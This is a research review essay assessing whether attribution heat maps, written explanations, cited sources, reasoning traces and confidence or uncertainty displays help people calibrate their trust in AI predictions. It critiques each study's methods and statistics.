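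In a laboratory study, eight people judged hotel reviews after an AI suggested a label for each review and highlighted words that were evidence for either label. All eight found the highlighted words confusing on their own, and they either ignored them or made up reasons for them. In Lai and Tan's earlier experiment, people without help were no better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so their sense of which words reveal a fake is a poor standard for judging a classifier that does much better.

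The researchers also gave participants descriptions of the patterns behind the predictive words, such as the tendency of invented reviews to mention prominent names. Language models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had proposed these patterns from a list of the words. With the descriptions, participants stopped puzzling over single words and reasoned about how people write. They compared the patterns with their own rules of thumb, accepting some and rejecting others.

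The paper's conclusion that the descriptions "supported calibrated trust" is too strong. Selective acceptance is calibrated only if people accept the accurate descriptions and reject the inaccurate ones, and eight people are too few to establish that. All eight were confused, but even if they had been a random sample, the share of all such readers who would be confused could plausibly be as low as 63%. In a separate crowdsourced experiment mentioned in the paper, people who had seen the descriptions became significantly better at spotting invented reviews without an AI's help than people who had seen only the words. This is better evidence that the descriptions teach something useful, but it doesn't show that they teach people when to trust an explanation.

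A convincing description can also be false. The researchers checked the descriptions by asking four language models to classify the reviews with and without them. The descriptions raised accuracy by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, so some of them must have captured real patterns, but the test used the whole set together and doesn't show which ones. Even a description that is true of the reviews may not be faithful to the classifier. The logistic regression can't recognize name-dropping. It only detects words such as "Chicago", and the description explains why those words help to classify the reviews.

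### Highlights beside written reasons

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal et al., 2026) compared people's reactions to highlighted words and written reasons. The 166 participants, all experienced online shoppers, each saw six product reviews that were either genuine or fake. Each review came with two explanations, an LRP heat map from a fake-review classifier and a written explanation by ChatGPT 5.0.

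Participants compared the two on a scale from −2, much better highlighting, to +2, much better writing. These were the averages:

| Quality | Average preference for the written account |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust in the system's decision | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants often found the heat maps confusing or arbitrary. One wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant", similar to the phrases that helped in the "problems" study. A few preferred highlights because they were faster.

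ChatGPT's written explanations had an advantage over colouring individual words on some reviews. One reviewer claimed to have bought a toy for a daughter's Christmas and later for a son's birthday. ChatGPT's explanation included the conflict between the two stories, which colouring can't show.

However, the trust score is a poor measure of trust itself. It had a correlation of 0.95 with satisfaction and 0.97 with ease of understanding, so participants were in effect rating which explanation they liked better overall. Every rating was also a comparison, so someone could strongly prefer the written account and still trust the heat map.

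More importantly, the experiment couldn't show whether either kind of trust was deserved, because Naveed and colleagues did not measure how faithful the explanations were. The heat maps and the written accounts also explained different models. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw it explain a wrong answer. It was also told to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", based on cues that ten people had mentioned in interviews. People would probably have liked such an account even if it had little to do with how ChatGPT reached its answer.

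Explanations that match people's expectations could reinforce their mistakes. The interviewees tended to find long, detailed reviews suspicious, but in the Chicago data, words for specific features of the room were signs of a genuine review. Fake hotel reviews written by crowdworkers may differ from fake product reviews, so the interviewees could be right about product reviews. But they had doubts themselves, and one who had believed that fake reviews were long and polished changed their mind after seeing the correct labels.

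### Doubting the map, doubting the model, and ignoring both

Suppose three people see a heat map that highlights the word "problems" in green in the sentence "No problems so far". Anna decides the heat map must be wrong but still trusts the classifier. Ben trusts the heat map and decides the classifier is defective. Carla has no opinion about either and stops looking at the highlights because they take too long to understand.

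Anna distrusts the explanation, so a deletion test would help her. She could remove "problems" and see the probability of a positive label fall. The same test would only strengthen Ben's distrust of the model, because it would confirm that the classifier relies on "problems", which he considers absurd. He needs to know that 70% of the reviews containing the word are positive. Neither piece of evidence addresses Carla's reason for ignoring the map, which is a case of disuse.

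Studies of under-trust often fail to separate these responses. Qu and colleagues asked participants about their trust in the classifier, while Naveed and colleagues asked which explanation made them trust the system's decision more. Neither group asked whether participants believed that the explanation accurately described the model, the question that would identify someone like Anna. The people who ignored the highlights in the "Chicago" study might have been responding in any of these three ways.

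People can also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to any explanation. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* reports an experiment in which an AI identified lies with 90% accuracy, but people working with it reached only 76%. They were especially likely to reject its confident predictions of deception, apparently because they didn't want to accuse anyone of lying, a reluctance that a better heat map wouldn't remove.

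### When the doubt is justified

Ben's reaction may be correct. An accurate heat map shows what a model relies on, which may be something that works only in the data it was trained and tested on.

The word "Chicago" can help a classifier identify invented reviews of Chicago hotels, but it doesn't work the same way for hotels in Houston. A classifier trained on the words in Chicago reviews had an F1 score of 0.88 on Chicago hotels, but 0.70 on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, where it missed 40% of the invented reviews. The habit of naming the city in invented reviews did carry over, since a classifier trained on the other three cities gave heavy weight to their names. A reader who distrusted the Chicago classifier because "Chicago" seemed an odd clue would have been wrong about its performance on Chicago hotels, but right to worry about using it elsewhere.

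A cue can even predict opposite labels in different domains. Qu and colleagues found that "minutes" predicted positive reviews of car products, which often took only minutes to install, and negative reviews of pet products, which often broke within minutes. High accuracy on new reviews of car products would not reveal this reversal.

A real pattern can also be a dangerous basis for a decision. Qu and colleagues mention a medical model in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. If patients with asthma had survived more often because doctors treated them more intensively, a hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care could endanger them. A doctor would be right to object to asthma counting as a good sign, even though the explanation was faithful and the pattern was in the records.

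A prediction can be trustworthy even if the model used a bad cue to make it. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a quarter of a classifier's features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy only if it changed when those features were removed. The simulated users discounted the marked features in LIME's explanations, and they identified most of the trustworthy predictions while accepting few untrustworthy ones. By the same standard, a reader who distrusts "Chicago" as a cue can still accept a prediction that stays the same when the word is removed.

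Unlike the simulated users, a person puzzled by "Chicago" has to work out whether to distrust it, and knowing why the word is predictive helps. Someone who knows that invented reviews tend to repeat the hotel's full name can foresee that "Chicago" will be little use in reviews of Houston hotels, where "Houston" might work instead.

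## What changes when the model is a large language model that writes its answers?

Most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments returned a label that people could check by reading the same text. A large language model returns sentences, often to answer a question the user asked because they didn't know the answer. Chatbots rarely show heat maps, and attribution scores for generated text are ambiguous unless someone specifies which part of the output they explain. Users are more likely to see supporting detail or a list of sources, which may give reasons to believe the answer without describing how the model produced it.

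### Highlights made by people and by machines

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) is the study closest to the earlier work on token-level explanations. Its model, a version of BERT, answered questions by copying a phrase from a passage rather than writing freely. The researchers first asked 40 people to answer similar questions and explain their answers, either in writing or by highlighting words in the passage. The participants' highlights overlapped by only about 20% with those from Integrated Gradients and conservative LRP, a version of LRP adapted to transformers.

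Another 136 people then judged whether eight answers were correct. Four were wrong, but the participants didn't know how many were. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had written them. Each display was shown to 15 or 16 participants.

| Question set | Display | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | No explanation | 79.2% |
| A | Only the answer highlighted in the passage | 71.7% |
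| A | Highlights by people | 71.9% |
| A | Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| A | Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| B | No explanation | 72.5% |
| B | Extract from the passage | 67.5% |
| B | Explanation by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| B | Explanation by people | 76.7% |

None of the differences within either set was significant, and the groups were too small to reveal modest effects. Across all displays, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

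Participants rated both kinds of machine highlights as less helpful than human highlights, by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale for Integrated Gradients. They found a plain highlight on the answer about as helpful as the human ones, which suggests that they mainly wanted to know where to look. Yet the group shown Integrated Gradients highlights was the most accurate. Pafla and colleagues speculate that unhelpful highlights made people examine the answers more carefully. But the group shown no highlights was almost as accurate, so the more appealing highlights may have lowered accuracy somewhat, or the differences may be due to chance.

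Highlights can make a wrong answer look right. In one example, BERT was asked what title Genghis Khan received posthumously and answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan". Conservative LRP highlighted "posthumously declared", which comes just before the wrong answer in the passage and resembles the wording of the question. A reader who looked only at the highlighted words could easily have accepted the answer.

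Among the 106 people who saw some kind of explanation, those who trusted the AI more tended to make fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.38). Pafla and colleagues see a danger that trust leads people to accept wrong answers. But participants rated their trust after answering all eight questions, and those who had spotted more wrong answers had good reason to trust the AI less. The correlation could therefore partly reflect good calibration. It would probably also be weaker with a more accurate model, since accepting every answer here gave a score of only 50%.

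Participants trusted the AI less when they saw ChatGPT's explanations than when they saw extracts from the passage, although both groups correctly judged 67.5% of the answers. The researchers had told ChatGPT to explain why each of BERT's answers was correct, even when it was wrong, and ChatGPT had no access to BERT's computation.

### Supporting detail, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied answers that people could not easily check against a passage. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a supposed language model called Theta. GPT-4o had written Theta's responses in advance, and half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and some with three links to sources. The table shows how often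 participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The rates in the bottom row are high partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible from the start. Participants also gave no answer before seeing Theta's, so the rates measure agreement, not reliance in the strict sense. The researchers assigned the displays at random, so the differences between columns still show how the displays influenced agreement.

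When Theta was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though 68% of their answers were still wrong. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they opened a source, 24.2% where they had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% where they had none. Participants chose whether to open sources, and more careful people may have been more likely to open them, which could explain part of the gap.

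The links were also unusually good. They led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so they tended to contradict Theta's mistakes. Poorer citations might not help in the same way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues define an inconsistency as a set of statements that cannot all be true at once, and they found one in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. They had not planted any of them:

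- Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
- It claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
- It claimed that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't.

Participants agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Without an explanation, the rate was about 73%, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. Some of the difference may come from the three questions themselves, since the researchers did not vary the contradictions independently of the questions. Each contradictory explanation also contained the fact that disproved the wrong answer, so people could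 find the right one without judging Theta's reliability, though most responses still agreed with the wrong answer.

Contradictions in prose are still much easier to notice than contradictions between heat maps. The two population figures appear in the same paragraph, and anyone who compares them can see that Brazil has less than two-thirds of the total. Software usually displays only one heat map, so the reader never sees a conflicting one. Even with both on screen, the reader would need to know what each method measured to tell whether the difference was a contradiction.

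### Labels that tell the truth about sources

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested whether showing people information about an answer's sources and coverage leads them to trust better answers more. For each of 30 questions, participants saw two answers, one better than the other, and said which they trusted more. They judged the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation: a list of supporting passages, links from individual statements to passages, or a note on whether the answer covered the topic broadly.

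Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links for individual statements produced 27 of these switches, lists of passages 23, and notes on coverage 19, though each kind of explanation came with different questions.

The explanations left participants little to work out about which answer was better. A weaker answer might carry a notice that it had "no traceable origin", while the better one came with its supporting passages. Participants also judged the same pair twice in a row, which may have encouraged them to change their minds. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

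The experiment shows that accurate information about sources can change which answer people trust. But some participants still preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical, and others said that sources didn't matter for questions of opinion. Because all the explanations were true, the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a citation that failed to support its claim.

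Giving people more access to evidence can also change their trust without changing their reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in a language model's answers about research papers to evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance and confidence did not change significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance.

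In the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, users could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Those who reported relying less on the AI used the evidence more. Together with the unopened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that optional evidence may mostly reach people already inclined to check.

### Reasoning on display

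Some language models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Chatbots may show users the trace or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text helps people who can follow an argument but probably can't solve the problem themselves. They asked high-school graduates to judge answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Half the answers were wrong. Each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

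The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
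| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than four points. According to the paper's abstract, both made people accept more answers regardless of whether they were correct, but the results don't support this for reasoning traces.

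Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. The experiment doesn't show that explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. The group that saw arguments for and against the answer had the best results, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point drop in how often people accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

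Participants said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments and had no part in producing the answers. Reasoning traces can also misdescribe a model's computation, but R1 had at least generated them on the way to its answer. The ratings therefore seem to reflect how clear or convincing the text was.

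Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7% versus 55.8%). A confusing trace may have served as a useful warning, although people may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who missed the flaws often still reported high trust.

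In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether people respond to errors in displayed reasoning. Sixty-eight people each asked a supposed chatbot six factual questions, and the reasoning in half of its replies contained a deliberate error. People accepted 94% of the answers when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. They also reported less trust in the information and in the system when the reasoning was flawed. Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

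The apparent drop in over-reliance when the reasoning was flawed may have come from people rejecting correct answers. In the paper's example, the chatbot correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning places Miami in California before reaching that conclusion. If the other questions followed this pattern, people who rejected an answer because of the flaw had good reason to doubt the explanation but rejected a correct answer. The high acceptance rate may also mean that many people already knew the answers.

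Some replies ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning" or "I am not fully sure about my thinking process". People accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 84% with the doubtful one and 91% with neither. Sun and colleagues paired each kind of sentence equally with sound and flawed reasoning, so the sentences did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound. They still changed people's decisions, much as a placebo explanation does, and by slightly more than a factual error did.

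Showing a model's reasoning can be especially harmful when the user knows something the model doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing a language model's reasoning increased trust and modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. When people had extra information, seeing the reasoning made them use that information less, even though they had been told what the AI lacked and had made their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Brief reasoning had about the same effect as extensive reasoning.

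### Testing attribution tools for language models

Some tools still produce heat maps for large language models. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that lets users group words into phrases or sentences before it applies Kernel SHAP. Users also choose a yes-or-no test for the model's reply, such as whether it contains the word "no". The tool removes different groups from the input, requests ten replies to each altered version and records the share that pass. Ten replies give only a rough estimate, since a true share of 50% could easily come out as 30% or 70%. The interactive version also limits the number of altered inputs to save time, which adds noise.

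In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o mini correctly declines to recommend a steak tartare restaurant to someone who won't eat raw meat. A user first scores whole sentences, then splits them into phrases because the result is unsatisfying. A fidelity score, based on how the model's replies change as the highest-scoring phrases are removed or added, rises from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues take this to confirm that the model followed the correct reasoning. It is good evidence that the replies depended on those phrases, but it doesn't show how the model combined them. A user who keeps regrouping words until the scores look right may also be looking for the explanation they expected, and the fidelity score reduces that risk but can't remove it.

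In the user evaluation, ten people used CafGa to create explanations and then rated it. On a seven-point scale, the six with machine learning experience gave it an average of 5.8 for helping them understand the language model, and the four novices gave it 6.3. Four other experts then compared these explanations with ones from two automatic methods, and 64% of the time they chose the CafGa explanation as the one that best informed them about the model's decision.

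The study therefore measured usability, perceived understanding and preference. It did not test whether anyone became better at recognizing wrong answers, so it provides no evidence about calibration. The paper's introduction nevertheless states that feature attributions "calibrate users' trust in model predictions", citing Bansal and colleagues. They concluded nearly the opposite, that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

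Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, evaluated a similar tool, FeatureSHAP, which scores meaningful parts of a programming request or a piece of code. They asked 37 people, nearly half of them doctoral students, to rate the faithfulness and usefulness of six explanations. The median rating for both was 4 out of 5. But to rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the highest-scoring parts matched their own view of what was important, so the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others.

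Vitale and colleagues also ran a more direct automatic test of faithfulness. They inserted irrelevant material into inputs, kept the cases where the model's output stayed the same, and checked how much credit FeatureSHAP gave to the insertion. Nonsense insertions received 1% to 5% of the credit on average, compared with 16% to 19% under random scoring. The test suits FeatureSHAP well, since the tool also scores material by how much the output changes without it. Still, the test provides evidence about the model that the participants' ratings could not.

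A short search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that showed people conflicting token attributions for a language model's output and tested how they responded. The closest was the expert comparison in *CafGa*, in which four experts each saw three attribution maps of the same output side by side. Boyle and colleagues asked them which map was most helpful, but did not ask whether the maps contradicted one another or which to believe.

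## Which displays and instructions bring trust closer to reliability?

Highlighted words don't show how likely a prediction is to be right, or how accurate the highlights are. Designers can add either kind of information to the display, teach users about the model beforehand, or have them think about the problem before they see the model's advice. Any of these can make people more cautious, but to improve calibration, they must widen the gap between people's trust in the model's right answers and their trust in its wrong ones.

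### Showing the model's confidence

Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest addition, showing people the model's estimate of its chance of being right. They asked 72 crowdworkers to use eight facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether people in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more, spread evenly over five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. The workers answered first, then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half also saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people.

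Workers who didn't see this message switched to the model about equally often in every confidence band. Those who saw it switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The model's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy, so these workers relied on the model more when it was more likely to be right. The effect was the same when they had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction.

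In a second experiment, one group saw each prediction with a bar chart of Shapley values instead of the model's confidence. Like people who saw only the prediction, they switched about equally often in every band. Each of these groups had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the charts clearly had less effect than the confidence message.

People could in principle have inferred the model's confidence from the bars, because the bars for and against a high income nearly cancel out when the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the longest bars looked sensible. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it looked just as sensible when the model was unsure.

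Better calibration did not make the final answers more accurate. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the workers were less accurate than the model in every confidence band. Because there were only two possible answers, one had to be right whenever the workers and the model disagreed, so the model was right in most disagreements, even when its confidence was low. Workers who kept their own answers in those cases gained nothing on average. Confidence scores should help more when people have information that the model lacks. The researchers tried to create that situation by withholding marital status from one version of the model and telling workers they had done so, but this made little difference.

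### Uncertainty within a written answer

A classifier's prediction has one probability, but a written answer may contain several claims with different levels of certainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways to show this uncertainty. They gave 192 American adults, nearly all with degrees, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

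One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the model's main claim, each with its own score. A third saw the answer as a heat map, with darker red behind words the model was less certain about. The control group saw no uncertainty scores.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
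|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The word-level display increased agreement by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so it did not make people more selective. A separate table in the paper would make the display look worse, since it puts agreement with wrong answers at 47.2% without uncertainty scores and 58.3% with the word-level display. The score for the whole answer was, if anything, harmful for both right and wrong answers, but neither its effect on overall agreement nor any difference in accuracy was significant.

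Seeing scores for each argument made people less confident in their own answers, but no more likely to check them. People who saw the scores searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the control group, and clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

The uncertainty scores may have been poor, so these results don't show that uncertainty displays are useless for written answers. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with accurate scores, since language models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. If most words in a wrong answer are pale, the display gives readers little reason to doubt it. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of finer detail, because the displays used different measures of uncertainty. GPT-4o mini estimated its own uncertainty for the whole answer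 and for each argument, while the word-level scores came from the probabilities it assigned to tokens as it wrote.

### The same red, a different claim

The word-level uncertainty display looks like an attribution heat map, but its colours show how probable the model found each word when writing it. Suppose someone asks whether a pregnant woman can eat brie, and a model replies, "No, brie can carry listeria." Dark red behind "listeria" on the uncertainty display means that the model gave that word a low probability, whereas dark red behind "pregnant" on an attribution display means that this word in the question strongly influenced the reply. A reader who confuses the two displays could mistake the least certain word in an answer for its main support.

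Villavicencio and colleagues calculated a word's uncertainty as 1 minus the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an uncertainty of 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.4. This score measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. The model might give "listeria" a low probability only because "bacteria" would have fitted as well, and it might give a false word a probability close to 1.

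### Showing how reliable the explanation is

Confidence scores describe the prediction, so they don't show whether the accompanying heat map is mostly noise. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that give each attribution score a credible interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the score, given the method's assumptions.

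The new versions treat the weights in each method's linear formula as uncertain and use the model's outputs for the altered copies of the input to calculate an interval of plausible values for each weight. The centre of each interval is the score that ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP would give. The intervals are wide when there are few copies or when the formula fits the outputs badly.

Suppose LIME explains the rating of a complaint that contains the words "terrible" and "slow". These invented scores show how the explanation could change with more copies:

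| Altered copies | "terrible" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.44) |
| 2,500 | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.26) | 0.32 (0.28 to 0.36) |

With 100 copies, an ordinary heat map would give "terrible" the darker colour. But the intervals overlap almost completely, and if the errors in the two scores are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that "slow" has the higher true score. The ranking means very little. With 2,500 copies, the intervals no longer overlap and "slow" comes first. (Intervals that overlap only slightly can still leave the order fairly certain, so overlap is a rough guide.)

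Slack and colleagues show a real case from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. With 100 altered copies, the intervals overlapped too much to identify the most important feature, but with 2,000 it was clearly the defendant being female.

They also derive a formula for the approximate number of copies that an explanation needs:

*n* ≈ 4*s*²*z*² / (*πW*²)

Here *W* sets the permitted width of the interval, *z* is 1.96 for 95% intervals, *s*² is the average squared error of the linear formula, and *π* is the average weight the method gives copies based on their closeness to the original. Halving the permitted width requires about four times as many copies. A developer can estimate *s*² and *π* from a small first batch, then decide whether a more precise explanation is worth the computing time.

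### What the intervals miss

An interval on a score covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of copies. With enough copies it shrinks to nothing, even if the linear formula describes the model badly. Take a program that returns 1 if a complaint contains "terrible", "awful" or both, and 0 otherwise. If LIME deletes each word half the time and weights all copies equally, its best linear formula is

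0.25 + 0.5 × terrible + 0.5 × awful

With unlimited copies, both scores are exactly 0.5 and their intervals have zero width. But the formula gives 1.25 when both words are present, 0.75 when one is, and 0.25 when neither is, so it is off by 0.25 in every case.

Slack and colleagues calculate a separate error term for this mismatch between the formula and the model. They prove that adding more copies removes the uncertainty about the scores, while the error term settles at the formula's remaining error. A display that shows only the intervals on the scores therefore leaves out this remaining error, which more computing can't fix.

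The intervals also don't account for the choice of method. Two methods that measure different quantities can both have narrow intervals and still give contradictory results. Intervals also can't prevent the misreadings that Schuff and colleagues found. Bars reduced some of those misreadings more than corrected colours did.

Slack and colleagues also ran a user study with 31 people and report that it showed their explanations accurately captured the importance of the most influential features. This is evidence about the quality of the scores, but it doesn't establish that people trust an explanation less when its intervals are wide, as calibration would require. Lay readers may need a simpler display regardless. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) class these Bayesian explanations as unsuitable for non-experts, though they base this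 on their own assessment rather than a test.

### Telling people about a model's limitations

Developers can also warn users before they start. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared five introductions to a system that estimates whether a mark on the skin is melanoma. The 418 British participants, recruited to resemble the national population, each saw 15 images. Each image came with a melanoma score, a score for how closely it resembled the training data, and an Integrated Gradients map. Because the study used images, the results may not carry over to text.

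One group saw no example predictions in its introduction. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The limitations group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction and its explanation.

The limitations group trusted the individual predictions more than the group without examples did, with average ratings of 0.73 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is odd, since the limitations group had been warned about fragility. People may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or the extra examples may have made the system feel more familiar. The limitations group did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, and this comparison is the best test of the warning itself.

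Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limitations affected calibration. They measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and one of six measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 images. For trust in individual predictions, the limitations group and the group without examples differed significantly on three of the six. But they did not report trust separately for right and wrong predictions, so the result doesn't show whether people could tell them apart.

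People's calibration didn't improve over the 15 images either, which is unsurprising because they never learned the correct diagnoses and so couldn't find out when the system was wrong. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy correlated with each other at 0.87 or higher, so most people probably answered the three questions as if they were one.

Like Yao's boundary cue for news items, the disclosure also gave people no way to tell which predictions to doubt.

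### Teaching people the task

Training can give users knowledge that they can apply to individual cases. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained people to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from invented ones, which untrained people do little better than by guessing. Some participants read guidelines drawn from research papers, for example that invented reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine ones are more specific about room layout. Others practised on ten reviews. After each answer they saw the correct label, the model's label and the ten most important words, coloured red if associated with invented reviews and green if associated with genuine ones.

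People did better after every kind of tutorial than without one, and the difference was significant for two kinds. But without further help, they still reached only about 60% accuracy on new reviews, while the classifier, a linear model, reached 86.3%.

In a second experiment, trained participants also had the model's help while they judged new reviews, and their accuracy rose above 70%. Lai and colleagues note that the best results were not significantly better than those in Lai and Tan's earlier experiment, which had no tutorials. After a tutorial, people did about as well with red and green highlights alone as with fuller help that included the model's label. The researchers think using highlights alone leaves people more in control of the decision.

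People's higher accuracy may come from following the model more closely rather than from noticing its mistakes. The colours show which way each word counts, so a person who has learned to read them can often guess the model's label from the balance of red and green. Lai and colleagues measured people's overall accuracy, which can't distinguish between the two.

Their third experiment compared the linear model with BERT. BERT was more accurate, at 90.9%, but tutorials and explanations from the linear model helped people more. For BERT, LIME highlights that showed direction worked better than attention weights, which did not show direction.

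The tutorials also taught participants that certain words were suspicious, but didn't always make clear why. Lai and colleagues recommend helping people reason about why a feature matters. Qu and colleagues later did this by showing puzzling words in common phrases.

### Making people think first

Designers can also change when people see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that push people to think analytically, such as requiring them to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. These features significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation beside each recommendation.

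Reducing over-reliance helps only if people don't also reject too much correct advice. Suppose that, in a task with two possible answers, forcing people to think lowers their acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 45% and of correct advice from 90% to 85%. If the model is right 70% of the time, people would catch 4.5 more mistakes per hundred cases and reject 3.5 more correct answers, a small gain. If the model is right 90% of the time, they would catch only 1.5 more mistakes and reject 4.5 more correct answers, making their decisions less accurate overall.

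*To Trust or to Think* also reports a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to reject the designs that reduced over-reliance. Users might also turn off such features if they could, especially when busy.

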